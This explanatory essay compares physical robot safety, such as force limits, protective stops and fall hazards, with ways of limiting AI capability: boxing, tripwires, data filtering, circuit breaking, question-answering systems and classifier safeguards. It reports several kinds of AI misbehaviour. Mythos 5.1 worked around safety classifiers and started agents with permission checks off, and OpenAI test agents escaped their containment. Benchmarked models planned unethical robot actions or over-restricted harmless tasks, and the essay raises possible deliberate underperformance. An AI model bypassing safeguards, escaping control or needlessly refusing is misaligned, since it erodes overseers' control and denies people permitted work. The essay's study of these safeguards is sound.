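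A robot that stops in a doorway can trap people behind it during a fire. Dragging a collapsed 80-kilogram robot takes almost 400 newtons if its coefficient of friction with the floor is 0.5, while rolling it on free wheels might take 16. The designer should choose a route that leaves room to walk past a stopped robot, forbid ordinary stops in doorways, and fit a release that lets people push the robot aside. An emergency stop should still work in a doorway, because the robot may be crushing someone there.

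The wheeled base keeps the robot from falling when its power is cut, but it must be checked for other hazards. It could run over someone's foot, and the robot might tip if it brakes hard while holding a box high. A protective stop still helps keep the base away from people while it travels, and an emergency stop can now end with the power off and the robot upright.

### Limits or stops as the main protection

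The argument for relying mainly on limits is that they don't depend on the robot recognising a person or finishing a movement in time. This matters more for a humanoid than for a fixed arm, because stopping a humanoid depends on some of its most complicated software working during an emergency.

The best objection to relying on power and force limits is that the biggest hazard, the fall itself, doesn't come from the motors. A robot with its centre of mass 0.4 metres up would have to weigh no more than about 400 grams to keep the whole energy of its fall below the 1.6 joules used earlier for a chest. Limits therefore can't be the main protection against the fall of any useful two-legged robot. They could still be the main protection against its arms, and the objection mostly disappears where a wheeled base can do the job.

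Supporters of stops can argue that having a robot sit down before anyone comes near removes most of the fall hazard and lets the robot work at full strength. Factories have kept robots and people apart for decades and know how to calculate the distance needed. Bivans wants robots to slow down, change course or pause depending on the situation, so that full stops become rare and fewer robots end up sitting in the aisles.

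However, the robot has to detect people early enough. If a worker came round a corner 1.5 metres from the robot in Agility's video, she would already be close enough for it to fall on her before it started to kneel. Cameras on the other side of the corner could give an earlier warning, but the stop would then also depend on those cameras and a communication link, and Agility has already seen a robot fall after losing its link. A gradual response has a similar weakness, since the safety system has to understand the scene well enough to choose the right response.

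Repeated trials could show how reliably the robots kneel. If 100 robots each knelt 50 times a day and one attempt in 10,000 ended in a fall, the fleet would average one fall every two days. About 30,000 attempts without a fall would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The fleet could make that many attempts behind barriers in six days, before anyone had to stand next to a robot.

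## What this shows about limiting an AI system's capability

An arm with weak motors stays weak whatever command it receives. Some AI researchers want similar protection for AI systems, including ones without a body. Capability limitation means making a system unable to do serious harm, rather than making it unwilling or stopping it when it tries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach "capability control" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The aim, according to the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), is to limit an AI so that it poses no threat whatever its motivations. Bostrom contrasts this with motivation selection, which tries to shape those motivations.

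If an AI system lacks the ability to cause a harm, preventing that harm doesn't depend on the system's aims or on whether it would accept being shut down. Developers who rely on motivation instead have to give the system the right aims and then find out whether they succeeded, while those who rely on a stop need a system that doesn't resist or avoid shutdown.

Not everything Bostrom counts as capability control works this way. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists four methods from his book, which resemble different parts of robot safety:

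- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels, much like a fence.
- Stunting restricts the system's intelligence or the information it has, and is the closest to a weak motor.
- Tripwires check for signs of danger and shut the system down, as a protective stop does.
- Incentive methods give the system reasons to cooperate. An arm has nothing comparable, and these methods still depend on what the system wants.

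The argument that motivation doesn't matter applies best to stunting, because a box has to hold even if the system looks for a way out, and a tripwire has to react in time.

General safety engineering offers some support for limiting an AI system's capability. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as a rope stronger than its load requires), safe fail (a system that stays safe when it breaks down) and procedural safeguards. They explain the principles partly by distinguishing risk, where engineers know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. This distinction helps the case for limiting AI because developers can limit the worst a new system can do without knowing how likely it is to act against their wishes, which nobody can reliably estimate.

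*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied the same four groups to machine learning. The longer *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen. Leaving out a hazardous material removes the need to control it, which was also Kletz's point about chemical plants. For machine learning, the recommended designs are models that people can interpret and models that ignore features with no causal link to the result. These designs should make wrong predictions less likely, but they don't make a system less capable. The engineering principles alone therefore don't show that capability limits will work for AI.

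### Why force limits work

Force limiting works on robots where four conditions hold, at least roughly:

1. Researchers can measure the threshold of harm on the people at risk. The pain tests in Mainz and Magdeburg did this.
2. The harm comes through a known channel. A blunt blow injures through force, pressure and energy, so limits on these cover every movement that could cause one.
3. The controller can't change the limit. A weak motor meets this condition.
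4. The robot can do useful work below the limit. It can sort small parts with very little force, for example.

This list, which no standard contains, follows from the cases where force limiting succeeded or failed, such as the arm with a knife, the software limit that a faulty program can raise, and the humanoid that has to carry heavy crates.

### Harm that needs no force

Even a robot that never hits anyone can cause serious harm. If the knob of an electric stove is 4 centimetres across and takes 0.3 newton-metres to turn, the robot has to push with 15 newtons at the rim, less than a third of what the lighter robot class allows. The hotplate may then release 2,000 joules every second, more than a thousand times the 1.6 joules used earlier for a chest, and none of that energy comes from the robot's motors. Handing someone the wrong pills takes about one newton, and opening a door so that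 a small child can wander into traffic takes little more.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested whether language models would refuse to cause harm of this kind. They put each model in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking something up. The researchers used another model to write 30 harmful instructions for each of nine kinds of misconduct. One was to give a patient medication labelled for someone else, and another was to ignore an emergency alarm.

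The model could refuse or reply with a plan of action. A separate language model then judged whether the reply violated the ethical principles of the American Medical Association. Across 72 models, the average violation rate was 54.4 percent, or about 147 of the 270 instructions. Individual models ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 percent, and the averages for the main model families also differed widely:

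| Model family | Developer | Average violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 13.5 |
| Gemini | Google | 28.0 |
| GPT | OpenAI | 36.9 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 63.4 |
| Gemma | Google | 64.4 |
| Llama | Meta | 80.7 |

Newer models did better. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to be harmless, the models refused only 11.9 percent of them on average, so the safer models weren't refusing everything. Within the Claude and Gemini families, though, models that refused more harmful instructions also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

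A force limit would have prevented few of these violations. It mainly helps against physical abuse, such as pushing a patient out of bed, and physical abuse accounts for 30 of the 270 instructions. In most families, violation rates were higher for tampering with medical devices and for delaying emergency help, which a robot can do without force by ignoring an alarm.

A written reminder to behave responsibly didn't help much either. It lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3 percent of the harmless instructions.

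These figures measure how often models planned something unethical, not how often a robot would hurt someone. The tests involved no physical robot and counted a minor violation the same as a lethal one. The instructions were also openly harmful, whereas a household robot is more likely to start a fire by overlooking a towel on the stove than by following an instruction to start one.

Tests of how models handle household hazards suggest that they have improved but remain unreliable. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test that included an instruction to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on. The most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10 percent of the openly hazardous tasks.

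*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 newer tasks, with hazards such as a blade pointing at someone or liquid near electrical equipment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, never simply went ahead with a harmful request. But to be fully correct, a response also had to be of the right type, identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. The model's responses met this standard in only 56.1 percent of single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of tasks with a sequence of images. It also placed unnecessary restrictions on almost half of the harmless single-image tasks.

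The images came from a video generator. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns that safety scores from simulations may not hold for real robots.

Designers can close some of these channels physically. A stove can have a lock that only a person can open, and a medicine cabinet can release only the drawer that matches a patient's wristband. These limits don't depend on the robot's controller. But each covers a single hazard that someone had to anticipate, whereas a limit on contact force covers every movement of the arm.

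### Measuring what a model could do

A harm threshold is much harder to set for an AI model than for a robot arm. Nobody can safely experiment to find how much help with a biological weapon is harmless. Developers therefore define thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help and test for them indirectly.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

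Tests of a model's capability can mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked with a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score about 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers had to remove questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

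ISO's contact limits are imperfect too, but another laboratory could discover that by repeating the measurements. An installer can run a motor at full torque to measure how hard it pushes. A language model's low score is harder to interpret, because the model might lack the ability, the testers might have asked the wrong way, or the model might have deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But it found that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

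The ways a model can do harm are also harder to list. They include code, advice, persuasion and any tool it operates, and no single quantity covers them all as force covers a blunt blow. Developers can still limit a model in one subject or one way of acting, as the next three examples show. The comparisons with robot parts are an interpretation, not the developers' findings.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

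O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning potentially dangerous biology. Their filter flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the collection. A milder version used a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recover harmless documents for the last phase of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch.

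The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge through fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

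This limit resembles a weak motor. There is no setting that restores the knowledge, because the model never learned it.

The same experiments included circuit breaking, which behaved more like a software limit. This method leaves the training data alone and later scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. A company that fine-tuned such a model could remove the protection by accident.

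A weak robot arm can still cut someone if it is holding a knife, and filtering has a similar gap. The filtered models could use an answer when the researchers gave them a passage that contained it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defenses the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

An attacker could also train the model for longer, much as a robot's owner could fit a bigger motor. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They note that filtering seems to suit precise facts better than general behaviour. It has not reliably prevented models from producing toxic text, perhaps because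 the ability to produce such text doesn't depend on a small set of documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But the researchers warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might be capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They advise against using filtering as the only safeguard.

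### A system that answers questions but has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes limiting how an AI system acts rather than what it knows. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Proposals for keeping goals from emerging in an AI system include asking it only about hypothetical situations and fixing its training objective independently of its interactions with the real world, so that the system gains nothing by influencing events.

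This is like keeping a robot arm's sensors and computer but leaving out the motors. The computer can then be as powerful as the designer likes, because the arm can't hit anyone. But it is much harder to check whether a trained network has developed goals than to check whether an arm has motors. The proposal also partly concerns the system's goals, so it isn't purely a limit on capability.

Someone could also make a system that only answers questions pursue a goal, by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which step would bring the goal closer and carries out the answer. To prevent this, developers would have to use software or contracts to control what people connect to the system. Bengio and colleagues also foresee using Scientist AI to research how to build even more intelligent AI safely. The limits on Scientist AI would not automatically apply to the systems that came out of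 that research.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Fable is available to the public, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

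Using classifiers to limit a model is like putting a software torque limit on a strong arm. The model keeps its full capability, and the classifiers determine which requests may use it. Anthropic can set the limit differently for different users, much as a humanoid's designer might unlock extra strength for heavy tasks. But someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

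The classifiers still block some harmless requests from ordinary users because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. At release, Anthropic had found no evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards that it would rate as critical.

An earlier version, Fable 5, combined a software limit with something closer to a weak motor. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A misleading prompt can't make Opus 4.8 do more than it is able to. But if the system fails to recognise a request as risky, the stronger model answers it.

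A software torque limit has to withstand a controller's mistakes, but an AI model may also find a way past its limits. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started other AI agents with the permission checks turned off.

These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Factory workers bypass machine guards for much the same reason. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them.

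### Can limits survive competition?

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, warns that an unconstrained AI will overtake a controlled one as soon as someone else is less careful. On this view, capability control, like slowing down research, only gives people time to find a better solution. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic.

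Robot makers face similar pressure, and standards reduce it by setting the same requirements for all of them. A robot's strength mostly endangers the people next to it, so a factory that limits its robots' strength protects its own workers even if a competitor doesn't. But a company that limits its AI does not protect anyone, including itself, from a competitor's unrestricted system. Voluntary limits therefore achieve less for AI than for robots, and the case for rules that bind every developer is stronger.

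Competition doesn't rule out limits altogether. Many customers don't need the most capable system, just as many factories don't need a robot that can lift 70 kilograms. For example, a hotel loses nothing if its booking program lacks information about virology.

### Many weak systems and new tools

Several systems that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Ten robots that each push with 50 newtons could press on one person with a total of 500, but they would all have to fit around her. Copies of an AI model don't need to be in the same place, so somebody can get around a limit that only restricts each copy's hourly work by running a thousand copies.

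It is harder to make up for missing knowledge by running many copies of a filtered model, because every copy lacks the same knowledge. But the copies might rediscover it together through experiments. A person could also divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests and send them to different systems. A provider can review all of a customer's requests together, but it can't see what the same customer asks a competitor's system.

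Tools can also restore a capability that developers removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and securing AI models, points out that a model trained without a dangerous capability may regain it through online search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. Their reply is convincing for a fact on a single web page, but less so if the model can combine details from dozens of technical papers that the person wouldn't understand.

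AI developers can follow ISO's rule for robots and assess the whole application. They can test a model together with the search engine, software and laboratory equipment it will use, and test it again when any of these changes. This is harder than testing a gripper, because a model that can write programs can make some of its own tools.

O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in a model that can use knowledge it didn't learn in training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could store dangerous but useful information in a separate database and give only trusted users access. Unlike the classifiers on Fable 5.1, this safeguard wouldn't have to hold back knowledge already in the model. The company would still have to choose the right users and secure the database.

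### When the dangerous capability is also the useful one

A robot that carries heavy crates can't be weak, and limiting an AI model's capability poses the same problem when harmful and useful work require the same skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the question of whether data filtering can work in such cases, using the example of attacking and defending computer systems. A person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it.

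Anthropic had to deal with this when it released Fable 5.1. The company lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with the model, although it is better at hacking than its predecessor. A stricter limit would have hindered the people who repair software.

Biology was easier to limit in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, where removing the dangerous material had no measurable effect on unrelated subjects. But some of that material was about viruses and gene transfer, so a vaccine researcher might still need it. How much a limit hinders users depends on their work, as it does with robots.

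If the job doesn't require the dangerous capability, a developer can leave it out, and the model's intentions then matter much less for that harm. If the job does require it, the developer has to rely on access controls, monitoring and the ability to shut the system down. These have to work even if the model tries to get around them, a problem the designer of an ordinary robot arm doesn't have.

Even a good capability limit doesn't justify neglecting other safeguards. In *Safe Design*, Hansson argues that the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments were no excuse for carrying fewer lifeboats. Similarly, a company that filters its training data should still monitor how people use the model, because users can supply the information that was filtered out.
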